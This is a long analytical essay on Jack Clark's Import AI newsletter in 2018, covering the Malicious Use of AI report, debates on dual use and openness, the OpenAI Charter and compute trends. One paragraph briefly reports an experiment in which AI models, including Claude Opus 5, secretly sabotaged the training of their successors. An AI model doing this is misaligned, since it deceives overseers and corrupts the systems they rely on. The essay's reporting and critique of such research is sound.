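# Import AI in 2018: malicious use, dual use and China's AI rise

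## The newsletter, its author and how an issue was built

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a former technology reporter, has written it since 2016. In a typical issue he summarises a few new papers and policy announcements, comments on where they might lead, and closes with a short science fiction story. In *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, the newsletter's current statement of purpose, Clark says he wants to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people.

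Throughout 2018 Clark worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory. In February he and 25 co-authors published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report on how criminals and states might misuse AI. In April OpenAI published its Charter, which set out its principles for developing very capable AI. "AI and Compute", another OpenAI publication, measured how fast the largest AI training runs were growing. Several governments also announced AI strategies that year. Clark wrote the newsletter during these events, so the 2018 issues show week by week how one insider drew policy arguments from research results.

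### From Bloomberg to OpenAI

Clark covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers at once) for The Register, a technology news site. He then moved to Bloomberg and was, by his own account, the world's only neural network reporter. A neural network is software that learns patterns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. In 2016, in the fourth issue of Import AI, he announced under the heading "OpenAI imports Jack" that he was leaving journalism to become OpenAI's Strategy and Communications Director. He wrote that the job meant explaining AI to journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else interested, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time.

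He kept that title for most of 2018, and perhaps all of it. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, used it before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 April. Smith (2018), a longtime New York Times journalist who hosts the podcast *Eye on A.I.*, still introduced him that way on 8 October. By June 2019 his title was "Policy Director", according to the first page of his *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) to the House science committee.

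Clark probably changed jobs between 8 October 2018 and 14 February 2019. 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope* introduces him as Policy Director, and was recorded on the day OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) dates that announcement to 14 February. The Next Web also calls him policy director in its account of the GPT-2 press coverage, though both outlets could have applied a later title to an earlier event. For at least the first nine months of 2018, then, the author of Import AI was also the head of communications at one of the laboratories he wrote about.

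His audience was small and specialised. A biography that the U.S. House of Representatives published for the April 2018 hearing puts it at more than ten thousand experts around the world. OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker page from 2022, gives more than 25,000 readers, and Clark's *About* gives 70,000. The latest figure is more than 100,000 a week, from *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. These figures all come from biographical notes, so they are probably Clark's own counts. By these counts, the readership has grown about tenfold since 2018.

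### The parts of an issue

A short item in *Import AI #99*, from June 2018, has nearly all the standard parts. It opens with the headline "When Good Measures go Bad: BLEU", followed by a one-line hook between ellipses: "When is an assessment metric not a useful assessment metric?" The body then covers the method and the finding. A researcher at the University of Aberdeen collected 284 correlations from 34 papers, each comparing BLEU, an automatic score for machine translation, with human judgments. The score worked for evaluating translation systems but not for other purposes, such as judging individual texts. In the next paragraph, labeled "Why it matters", Clark advises researchers to keep a metric within the domain it suits. The item ends with a link to the paper.

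Longer items have more labelled paragraphs ("Dataset", "Technique", "Results"), and Clark often adds a doubt of his own. In the same issue he reported that a new method beat its baselines on Atari games, then said he was "a little skeptical" of the comparison because better systems had come out since the baseline. Six issues from the first half of the year (82, 92, 94, 95, 98 and 99) contain five to nine items each. Most items are about technical papers, and the rest are about governments, companies and open letters. From issue 98, a reader named Matthew van der Merwe contributed a policy section.

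The issues are numbered but not dated. One repost of Clark (2018), in *Import AI*, dates issue 102 to 9 July 2018. Counting by weeks from there puts issue 75 on 1 January and issue 127 on 31 December, which makes 53 issues if Clark never skipped a week. The count also puts issue 94 on Monday 14 May, which fits Clark's invitation in that issue to a talk he was giving "on Friday", 18 May.

Two regular features come after the main items. "OpenAI Bits & Pieces" has brief notices about Clark or his employer, and he left it out when he had nothing to announce. "Tech Tales" is the closing story, usually written by Clark, with a list of its inspirations. In *Import AI #82*, he imagines retired AI agents in a simulated game preserve who discuss how humans once trained them through pain. The story in issue 95 follows billionaires who build automated cities and pay people to have their brains wired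 into them; its inspirations include the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. In fiction, Clark could take an idea decades further than he reasonably could in a "Why it matters" paragraph, without having to defend it as a forecast.

Clark wrote for people who knew the field, and he seldom defined its terms. "Compute" is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. In issue 81 he called it the "strategic determiner" of AI research, in an item about a game-playing agent from Google's sister company DeepMind that used 500 processors and took in 250,000 frames a second. "Dual use" describes a technology that serves both civilian and military ends, or both helpful and harmful ones. Clark applied the label in the same issue to a Google experiment that ran on 450 graphics chips at a time. He reasoned that whoever owns the biggest computers will run into dangerous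 uses first, and can warn everyone else before the same work can run on a laptop. OpenAI had an official definition of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which its co-founder Greg Brockman gave to Congress in June 2018 as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*).

### Wikipedia arguments, step by step

The first item in issue 95, from May 2018, is a good example of how Clark moved from a result to a political worry. It covers *Conversations Gone Awry*, a paper by researchers at Cornell University, the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, a Google offshoot. They studied whether the opening of an online conversation predicts that it will end in a fight.

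As Clark describes the study, the researchers took 1,270 conversations from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Half became aggressive after the opening comments and half stayed civil. To sort them, the team combined Jigsaw's comment-scoring software with labels from paid human raters. The conversations were short, averaging 4.6 comments. The researchers then coded the openings for signs of politeness: thanks, "please", and softeners such as "I think" or "I believe". They also found that direct questions were more common in conversations that later turned aggressive, as were comments that began with "you". To predict which conversations would turn aggressive, they used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs such features and outputs a probability.

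| Who or what made the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People | about 72% |
| Variant of the system with much more training data | 64.9% |
| The system | 61.6% |
| Simpler baselines (word counts, lists of emotional words) | about 56% |

Clark called the 64.9% figure "a little dubious", because the extra data might have led the model to memorise quirks of its training set. Half of the conversations turned nasty, so guessing would score 50%. The system's score is slightly more than halfway between that and the human score. Clark described its method as nothing too fancy.

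Clark begins "Why it matters" with the charitable reading, in which such a system helps people avoid ugly arguments. He then points out that a very similar approach could pick out conversations likely to produce political views that the system's builders oppose. The procedure is to collect conversations, label how they ended, code how they began and fit a model, and the labels could record dissent just as well as rudeness. He ends by saying it would have been nice to see this acknowledged in the paper.

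The inference holds for the procedure but may not hold for the politeness cues, and a detector of political opinion would need its own labels and features. Clark also oversells the result when he writes that systems like this can "effectively categorize" subtle interactions. Half of the test set was hostile, but the share on real discussion pages is presumably lower. If one conversation in twenty turned hostile and the system erred equally often on hostile and civil conversations, about twelve of every thirteen alarms would be false, and a volunteer moderator would switch the tool off.

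I think that low accuracy weakens Clark's warning less than it weakens the benign use, though.

A government hunting for dissenters can tolerate many false alarms, because the people it wrongly flags suffer the consequences. Clark did not make this argument, but his point depends on it. He repeated the complaint about missing acknowledgements in issue 97, when covering a technique for faking video of politicians, and in issue 98, when covering drones designed to detect violence in crowds.

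### Reporting on an employer and its rivals

Clark's job at OpenAI was to explain AI to journalists, researchers and regulators, and he wrote the newsletter in his spare time for much the same people. In the 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours he called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time talking technology through with policymakers and others. He also urged listeners to start their own newsletters, though he first warned that this advice was "incredibly biased" because he wrote one himself. He said political staffers everywhere wanted more to read about AI, and that writing for them was a good way to befriend possible future colleagues.

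That overlap gave him knowledge that few reporters had. It also gave him reasons to favour OpenAI, be hard on its competitors, or pick subjects that made its concerns look urgent. Readers could allow for this only if they knew where he worked, which he disclosed inconsistently in the 2018 issues.

Clark discloses his affiliations most clearly in issue 99, where he links to the hearing at which he "testified on behalf of OpenAI and the AI Index", a Stanford project he helped to run that tracks progress in the field. But the disclosure comes in an item about an article by Will Hurd, the congressman who chaired the hearing. In the item just before it, Clark cites AI Index figures as evidence that AI is changing the economy, without mentioning his role. Issue 95 covers OpenAI's work on the video game Dota alongside projects by Facebook and DeepMind, without identifying OpenAI as his employer.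 In issue 93 he mentions the "Malicious Actors" report, meaning the one he had co-written in February, but doesn't say that he was an author. The archived text of issues 92, 95 and 98 never says that he worked for OpenAI.

A job advertisement in issue 97 makes the separation between the newsletter and OpenAI even less clear. Clark offered about $25 an hour for someone to edit "the OpenAI blog" on Sunday nights, but asked applicants to use the subject line "Import AI editing job". He may have typed the wrong name, since Sunday-night hours suit a newsletter published on Mondays better than a company blog.

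Clark showed no obvious grudge against rivals. In *Import AI* 92, he reported that Google's custom chips could train a standard image classifier in as little as 30 minutes, and he recommended Google co-founder Sergey Brin's annual letter for its attention to compute and safety. He was sharper when Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones businesses and passes for human. He relayed the public's objections with relish and described the caller as the "appendage of a fantastically profitable multinational tech company".

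Clark was gentler with OpenAI's research, mostly because he gave it so little space. Issue 99 opens with a paper on generating fraudulent web addresses, which Clark uses to argue that the same AI components serve attackers and defenders. Further down, "OpenAI Bits & Pieces" has two sentences on a new OpenAI language model, the first GPT. He calls the result interesting and does not ask who might misuse it. Eight months later, OpenAI withheld the full version of its successor, GPT-2, over worries about malicious applications. Keeping the notices short was a decent way to avoid advertising his employer, but it also meant he didn't ask OpenAI the question he asked Cornell and Google.

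Clark's conflict of interest is larger today, because he is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and its Head of Public Benefit. The newsletter still has its hooks, its "Why this matters" paragraphs and its Tech Tales. In *Import AI 482*, in November 2026, Clark reported a test of scientific judgment in which, at default settings, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra coped reliably with a simulator that left out real physics. The item has no note about his employer. A week earlier, in issue 481, he reported a result that reflected badly on Anthropic. In an experiment on whether AI systems would secretly sabotage the training of their successors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was one of the two strongest saboteurs, planting its hidden task in about half of its runs.

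## The Malicious Use report and the argument about dual use

Clark's complaint that researchers ignore how people could abuse their inventions grew out of a project he had joined a year earlier. On 19 and 20 February 2017, Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". On the first day, experts gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants split into groups to think up attacks and then defences. The next day, a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and tractable. Clark and his OpenAI colleague Dario Amodei attended the workshop.

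*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, came out of a year of drafting and further research. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counts 26 authors from 14 institutions. Three of them (Clark, Amodei and Michael Page) worked at OpenAI and also wrote its announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). Staff from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft had attended the workshop, but no author listed any of those companies as an affiliation. This was awkward for a report about publishing habits, because those companies published a great deal of AI research.

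### From properties to threats

Brundage and colleagues define malicious use loosely, as any practice meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They consider only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years. They leave out accidents, mass unemployment and races in which competing groups neglect safety.

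They begin with the claim that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". A program that searches software for weaknesses is useful to the person who wants to repair them and to the person who wants to break in. A drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. The authors then argue from more specific properties:

| Property of AI systems | What the authors expect from it |
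| --- | --- |
| They can do a task faster or more cheaply than people, and extra computers or copies multiply the output | More people can afford an attack, repeat it often and go after targets that were not worth the effort before |
| New methods spread fast, often within days or weeks | Attackers gain abilities soon after researchers do |
| They can exceed human ability | Attacks become possible that nobody could carry out by hand, such as steering every drone in a large swarm |
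| They put distance between attackers and victims | Attackers are harder to identify and may feel less reluctance |
| They have unsolved weaknesses of their own | Anyone who deploys AI gives attackers something new to exploit, such as a car that misreads an altered stop sign |

The Malicious Use report argues that these properties expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

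The report's best example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Ordinary phishing sends similar messages to huge numbers of people and gets very few replies. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one victim and writes as a friend or colleague would. This works better, but the labour makes it expensive. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers no longer have to choose between reaching many people and fooling them. They may not even need to speak the victim's language. The whole argument holds only if nobody develops adequate defences in the meantime.

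The Malicious Use report applies this reasoning to three domains. In digital security, its evidence came from experiments. Researchers at the security firm ZeroFox, for example, had built a system that wrote tailored tweets and persuaded many users to click on a link. According to the report, there were no known publicly documented attacks that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a hacking conference, expected one within a year.

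*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned that cheap robots could threaten physical security. The Islamic State was already attacking with hobby drones under human control, and autonomy would let one person launch many at once. Defences such as radar, nets and lasers are expensive and protect one place at a time, so the report predicted that attackers would have the advantage for a while. In one of its fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry. For political security, it predicted that states would automate surveillance and propagandists would forge video. Face-swapped pornography spread across Reddit in late 2017, while the report was being written. The report also predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

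### Four mild recommendations and a contentious one

Almost nobody would object to the report's four formal recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take dual use seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow practices from computer security, such as red teaming, which means paying people to attack your own system. A wider range of people should join the discussion.

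The report's questions about openness caused more trouble. AI researchers published their methods by default, and often their code too. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some findings should be published late, in part or not at all. They treated openness as a scale that runs from a vague description, through an outline of the algorithm, to working code with a trained model and a tutorial. The less a team releases, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which slows down both criminals and honest researchers.

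The Malicious Use report offered several mechanisms as questions for research. A team could assess the risks of a result before publishing it, or share it only with organisations that meet certain security standards. Under "central access licensing", customers use a system on the provider's computers and never receive the code, so the provider can limit how fast they use it and forbid abuse in its terms. The report warned companies against using misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. It also said restrictions on code were unlikely to work fully, because some people would not comply and capable states could steal the code.

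### Clark's leap to "omni-use"

Within about a week of the report's release, Clark, one of its co-authors, promoted it in *Import AI #83* under the heading "IMPENDING PROBLEM KLAXON" and went further than the report had. He wrote that people can misuse axes, electricity and lab benches too, but that AI is especially dangerous because it runs on generic hardware, is mostly open-source software, and improves through research that anyone can follow. He called it "omni-use" where the report had called it dual-use. He therefore concluded that regulation to keep bad people from doing bad things with AI is "(mostly) a non-starter". He wanted new governance regimes, community norms and standards on sharing information, and in April he made the case for norms to Congress.

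Cheap hardware and open code support part of this conclusion. Once a program is on thousands of ordinary computers, no one can recall it. The Malicious Use report makes the argument better in its appendix, by comparing AI with cryptography. Both consist of algorithms that run on general-purpose machines, have many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. Governments had tried to control cryptography through export rules, with poor results, and the report advised against repeating this with AI, or at least urged great caution.

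But a law can punish the fraud, or restrict something else the attacker needs, without controlling copies of a program. The report itself describes many such points of control. One company, DJI, had about 70% of the world's consumer drone market. Developed countries already limited access to explosives, and many countries required owners to register their drones. Email providers and social networks could filter what passed through them. Clark's own comparisons also weaken his argument, since governments regulate electricity heavily despite its very wide range of uses.

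His hardware premise is also weaker than it looks. In the same issue he quotes Yann LeCun, Facebook's best-known AI researcher, who said that his students at New York University had far fewer graphics chips than they would get as interns at the company. Although the chips were generic, few people had many of them. A finished system can run on few chips even if training it takes many, and a government could regulate the few organisations able to do the training. Brundage and colleagues raised this possibility when they asked whether anyone could monitor the world's computing hardware, much as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

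Norms have a similar weakness. A criminal who already has the code can ignore a norm as easily as a law, so norms have to work earlier, on the researchers who decide what to release. Clark seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that publishing nearly everything was "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future". But if researchers can choose to publish less, a legislature could also require them to. Clark needed a further reason to prefer norms, for example that researchers understand the risks better or can act sooner. The report gives one, the fear that officials without technical knowledge would write bad rules. Clark left it out of issue 83, and without it his "non-starter" conclusion does not follow.

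### Five cases from the newsletter

Clark kept returning to the idea over the next four months, usually when a new paper gave him an example. Issue 83 already had one, a system that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had trained to imitate a person's voice from a small number of recordings. Clark foresaw attackers recording someone through a hacked device and then making the voice say anything they liked. But he admitted that the best versions needed a hundred samples and still sounded "like a troll speaking from the bottom of a well".

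In May, Clark (2018) covered a 27-gram self-steering drone in *Import AI #94*. Researchers in Zurich and Bologna had shrunk an existing navigation network, DroNet, until it ran on a processor drawing less than 94 milliwatts at peak. It handled 12 images a second, enough to fly and avoid collisions in real time. Clark wrote that 3D printing, cheap electronics and open-source parts could let people build dangerous machines, and noted that the paper did not discuss this. He also called the drone "somewhat primitive". The drone is strong evidence that capable software was moving onto tiny, cheap devices, but weak evidence about weapons, because avoiding an obstacle is much easier than finding a particular person and such a small aircraft cannot carry much.

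*Deep Video Portraits*, which Clark covered in issue 97, worried him more. The system transferred one person's head position, expression and eye movements to footage of another. It needed less data than earlier methods and left fewer visible errors. The researchers demonstrated it by putting Barack Obama's expressions on Vladimir Putin and Ronald Reagan, but the applications they discussed were ones like matching an actor's lips to a dubbed soundtrack. Clark called this "an astonishing absence of consideration". He expected states and extremists to use such tools, but gave no figures on how often the fakes deceived viewers. He also doubted that anyone could control the technique, and thought trying might harm useful science.

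A week later he covered a drone system for spotting violence in crowds. The researchers had trained it on about 2,000 images of people acting out attacks such as stabbings and punches, and it classified some kinds of violence with more than 90% accuracy. Clark pointed out that the performances were overacted and quite unlike real fights, so the accuracy figure might be meaningless outside the dataset. The team still planned to try the system at a music festival in India that month. Clark found it "a little sad" that they had not discussed repression, and asked AI researchers to acknowledge in their papers that their work is omni-use, before the public criticised them.

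The last case was the phishing study in issue 99, by researchers at the security company Cyxtera. With AI, the share of fraudulent web addresses that got past automated detectors rose from 0.69% to 20.90%. These rates measure success against software, and a person would still have to fall for the linked page. The researchers had set out to simulate an attacker, so Clark did not complain that they had failed to discuss misuse. Security researchers routinely discuss it, which is some support for the report's advice to learn from them.

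The cases are good evidence that useful research is often also harmful, and that researchers were slow to mention this. They provide much less evidence about regulation. The drones are physical products, which governments can license, and festivals need permission to fly them over a crowd. Only the voice and video systems fit Clark's description of software that nobody can recall once it is released, and even those came from research groups that could have kept their code private.

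Clark also came to use "omni-use" more loosely. In *Import AI 151*, in 2019, he called drones "an omni-use platform" in an item about aircraft that dodge thrown objects. Drones are physical machines with serial numbers and a dominant manufacturer. If they are omni-use, the word no longer means that something is hard to regulate, only that it has many uses.

### The critics and their answers

Some early critics thought the report was too frightening. The Guardian's *Worry less about the march of the robots, more about techno panic* (2018) opens with the bomb-carrying cleaning robot and places the report in a long series of warnings about AI. The British analyst Jon Collins made a more precise objection in *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018). He argued that risk is probability multiplied by impact, but the report describes many things as "plausible"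 without estimating how likely they are, so readers cannot tell whether to spend money on defending against phishing or against cleaning robots that carry bombs.

The Malicious Use report had said that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and with no recorded AI attacks to count, any percentages would have been guesses. It did offer some rough rankings. It described the most destructive attacks, such as those on sites holding weapons of mass destruction, as also the least likely, because the owners of such targets have the most to lose and would adopt defences early. Collins is still right that this leaves most of the list unsorted. Even rough guesses, labelled as such, would have helped a government decide where to begin and let later readers check their accuracy.

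Defenders of open research attacked the proposals on publishing. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* argues that bad actors will get hold of AI anyway, and that secrecy mainly hurts people who want to check systems for bias or security flaws. Companies already hid much of their work, and other scientists often could not replicate AI results. The article overstates the report's proposals, because the report asked whether to withhold some results and never recommended keeping AI "in the hands of a select few". But the article's point about outside scrutiny is serious. Central access licensing in particular requires the public to trust the provider, and some people at the Oxford workshop considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI.

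The dispute intensified in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced it to separate disagreements over how much harm misuse would do compared with closing research off, whether withholding a system would prevent much misuse in practice, and what more advanced systems would make necessary. Someone could think GPT-2 was harmless and still favour caution as practice for a more dangerous successor.

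The best reply to the defenders of openness was Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Many of those defenders had borrowed their case from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps the defence because the manufacturer can then repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that we can't assume the same of AI research. Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on things like whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have made the discovery on their own. No software patch, for example, can fix the public's trust in a familiar voice. One of their examples is Grover, a fake-news generator that a University of Washington team built to study the threat and released along with the code for building it.

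Allan Dafoe was also an author of the Malicious Use report, which recommended importing practices from computer security "where applicable". That qualifier makes the two positions compatible. But the later paper shows how easily people could take the recommendation as a reason to publish everything, which is nearly the opposite of what Dafoe and his co-authors intended.

### Misuse since then

The report's five-year window closed in early 2023, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of its authors, had spoken of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's announcement. The clearest cases came after the first five years but within ten. In May 2025 the FBI warned about fraudsters who imitated senior US officials with AI-generated voice messages. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations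 and extort them. In November it described a spying campaign against about thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Anthropic's estimate the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though only a handful of the break-ins succeeded and the model sometimes invented results.

These cases fit the report's central prediction well. One criminal did work that would once have taken a team, and the spies automated skilled labour, as the report had predicted for spear phishing. Voice cloning went from Clark's troll in a well to an FBI warning in seven years. None of the cases involves a robot or a drone, so they don't confirm the physical scenarios.

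Anthropic has a stake in the evidence it reports, because Clark and his fellow co-founder Amodei co-wrote the 2018 report and the company markets itself partly on its attention to such dangers. It also sees only what its own customers do. It could detect these intruders and close their accounts because they were using Claude on terms much like the report's central access licensing. A criminal who downloads an open model and runs it on their own machine leaves no such record with the model's developer, so laboratories' threat reports probably undercount the kind of misuse that Clark's argument was about.

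## The OpenAI Charter, Clark's testimony and "AI and Compute"

The Malicious Use report left open whether laboratories should sometimes hold back their results. OpenAI answered that question for itself in April 2018 in its Charter, a page of principles for pursuing AGI. Clark attached the full text to his written testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 April. He told the members that publicly committing to such standards should become easier and more acceptable for companies.

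### The Charter's four parts

In the Charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It planned to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so.

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its main fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also expects to need a lot of money, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders.

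Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI commits to doing safety research and persuading others to use it. This section also contains the promise to stop competing. Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI's effect on society. "Cooperative orientation" covers working with other institutions and publishing research.

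Two of these parts conflict. OpenAI says it fears a hurried race, but a laboratory that stays at the front gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Its position makes sense only if the influence it gains by staying there outweighs the harm of speeding up the race, and the Charter contains no argument for that.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. A laboratory in a close race falls behind if it pauses to test, unless its rival stops competing and helps it. OpenAI therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

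This promise is unusually specific for a laboratory, but it has large gaps. OpenAI did not say who would estimate the probability, or who would decide whether a rival's values were good enough. The promise applies only when the other project is ahead, so a laboratory that believes it is winning never has to act on it. It also works best with only two competitors, because a third close behind would keep pressure on the leader after OpenAI had stepped aside.

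### Publishing less: GPT-2

The Charter's sentence on publishing had consequences much sooner. OpenAI wrote that it then published most of its research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

Ten months later, in February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2. It released a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the full version, the training data and the training code. The announcement quoted the Charter's sentence and described the decision as an experiment. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), in November. The argument for releasing a model in stages is that a laboratory can't take it back once it is published.

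In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), says the worry about releasing GPT-2 was "obviously" misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive systems so that society can adjust to each. GPT-2 turned out fairly harmless, but nobody knew that in February 2019, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether waiting was reasonable. If the delay did lead to OpenAI's main release strategy, OpenAI gave up little to get it.

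### Does the Charter still stand?

Altman's document, dated 26 April 2026, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival.

That goes a little beyond the evidence, since leaving a promise out of a new document does not revoke it. In June 2026, OpenAI's website still presented the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. The Charter's four parts, including the promise, match the text Clark gave Congress word for word. But in its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work, so the Charter seems to be formally in force but no longer used in practice.

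Altman also pledged to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. His document already falls short of this pledge, since it doesn't mention the Charter or explain what became of the promise. The nearest replacement is his expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't specify what would trigger this cooperation, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to give way to anybody.

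heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) put the change down to a shift of interest from a future AGI to present questions of power and prosperity, and suggested that political pressure may have played a part. The old worry about racing has come back since. In September 2026 Altman said in an interview that AI companies needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks, and hinted at a coordinated plan, as Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An agreement that binds every leading laboratory would at least solve the problem of the third competitor.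 It would also ask less of OpenAI than the Charter did, because nobody would have to abandon their own project.

### What Clark asked Congress for

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 was two pages long and came at the end of a longer argument. In his testimony, Clark asked for shared ethical norms, more university training in AI and government measurement of the technology.

Clark's case for norms was better than the one he had made in the newsletter in February. He repeated that older forms of control "don't seem to apply" to software that runs on standard hardware. He said developers should therefore think carefully before releasing something that others could easily use to cause harm, and should examine their own work as an attacker would. But he now presented norms as a step towards regulation. Once researchers, companies and officials had agreed on conventions, he said, those could become "templates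 for law". This avoids the odd conclusion of issue 83 that law was mostly unworkable.

Clark cited the response to biased AI systems as proof that norms work. After researchers exposed the bias, the operators had usually made substantive changes without any law requiring it. The example fits researchers who decide what to release, because they too have reputations to protect, but it doesn't apply to fraudsters. Clark asked only for more conversations with political staff and agencies, and a workshop in Washington on malicious uses.

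He argued that companies were hiring academics away from universities, and taking students earlier in their careers, while funding failed to keep up with the number of people who wanted to study AI. His best figures, given in a footnote, are for the University of California at Berkeley, which had 474 applications for doctoral places in AI in 2011 and admitted 13 people. By 2018 it had 2,229 applications and admitted 46. The share admitted fell from 2.7% to 2.1%, even though the number of places more than tripled. Berkeley's department is very popular, and applicants usually apply to several, so the figures probably overstate the national shortage.

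Clark wanted the government to endow doctoral places directly, because professors would have to spend time applying for larger grants. He also wanted it to fund students from abroad. He argued that a stronger university system would keep the United States at the front of research and able to shape global norms. He also asked for retraining programmes, since the new jobs would need different skills from the jobs lost to automation.

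The request for measurement was the most original of the three. Clark listed what he couldn't find out for the AI Index. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret. Robotics had no standard test environments, and there was little information on where companies and governments were using AI, or on whether it was ready for fields like healthcare. Forecasts disagreed on whether AI would cause a net loss or gain in jobs. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected AI to destroy about 7 million jobs and create 2 million, while the research firm Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million.

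Clark suggested public competitions, a lead agency for measuring AI (probably NIST, the US standards institute), and perhaps a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress before it closed in 1995. He suggested these because he thought officials would get the most accurate view of AI by learning about it themselves, however well-meaning the witnesses. His own employer, OpenAI, had much at stake.

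### How OpenAI measured compute

Four weeks after the hearing, on 16 May, OpenAI published its own measurement of one input to AI progress. *AI and compute* (2018) measures the compute used to train a single system. Better algorithms and data also drive progress but are much harder to count.

The unit is the petaflop/s-day, a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. OpenAI estimated the computation used in training in two ways. Where a paper described the system in enough detail, the analysts counted the operations needed to process one example. They multiplied this by three, because learning from the example takes about twice as many additional operations, and then by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip and the days of training, and assumed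 that the chips did useful work about a third of the time.

They could test the methods against each other on AlexNet, the image classifier that started the neural network boom in 2012. It had trained for five or six days on two graphics chips:

- Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.
- Counting chip time gave 0.0058.

The close agreement was partly luck, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough here because the increase across the graph is so large. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times as much as the system at the other end.

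A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they take about 62 months, close to the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017. OpenAI got the 3.4-month figure by fitting a line through all its data points, so the match is a useful check.

OpenAI first published the figure as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), posted a day after the analysis, preserves the original wording. The correction hardly changes the trend. OpenAI also changed the doubling time it used for Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip, from 18 months to two years. That lowered the growth expected under Moore's law over the period from 12-fold to 7-fold, and made the AI trend look more exceptional.

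Faster chips explain only part of the rise. OpenAI attributed it mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most large results of 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics chips. In the next two years they used 10 to 100, and after that new methods and specialised chips made much larger runs practical. By 2018 the biggest runs used hardware that cost several million dollars. This weakens Clark's testimony to Congress about standard hardware. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on chips Google had designed for AI, and very few organisations could afford a run of that size.

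OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. It concluded that work on safety and malicious use had to start at once, because systems "far outside today's capabilities" might be coming.

### The bill, and what happened next

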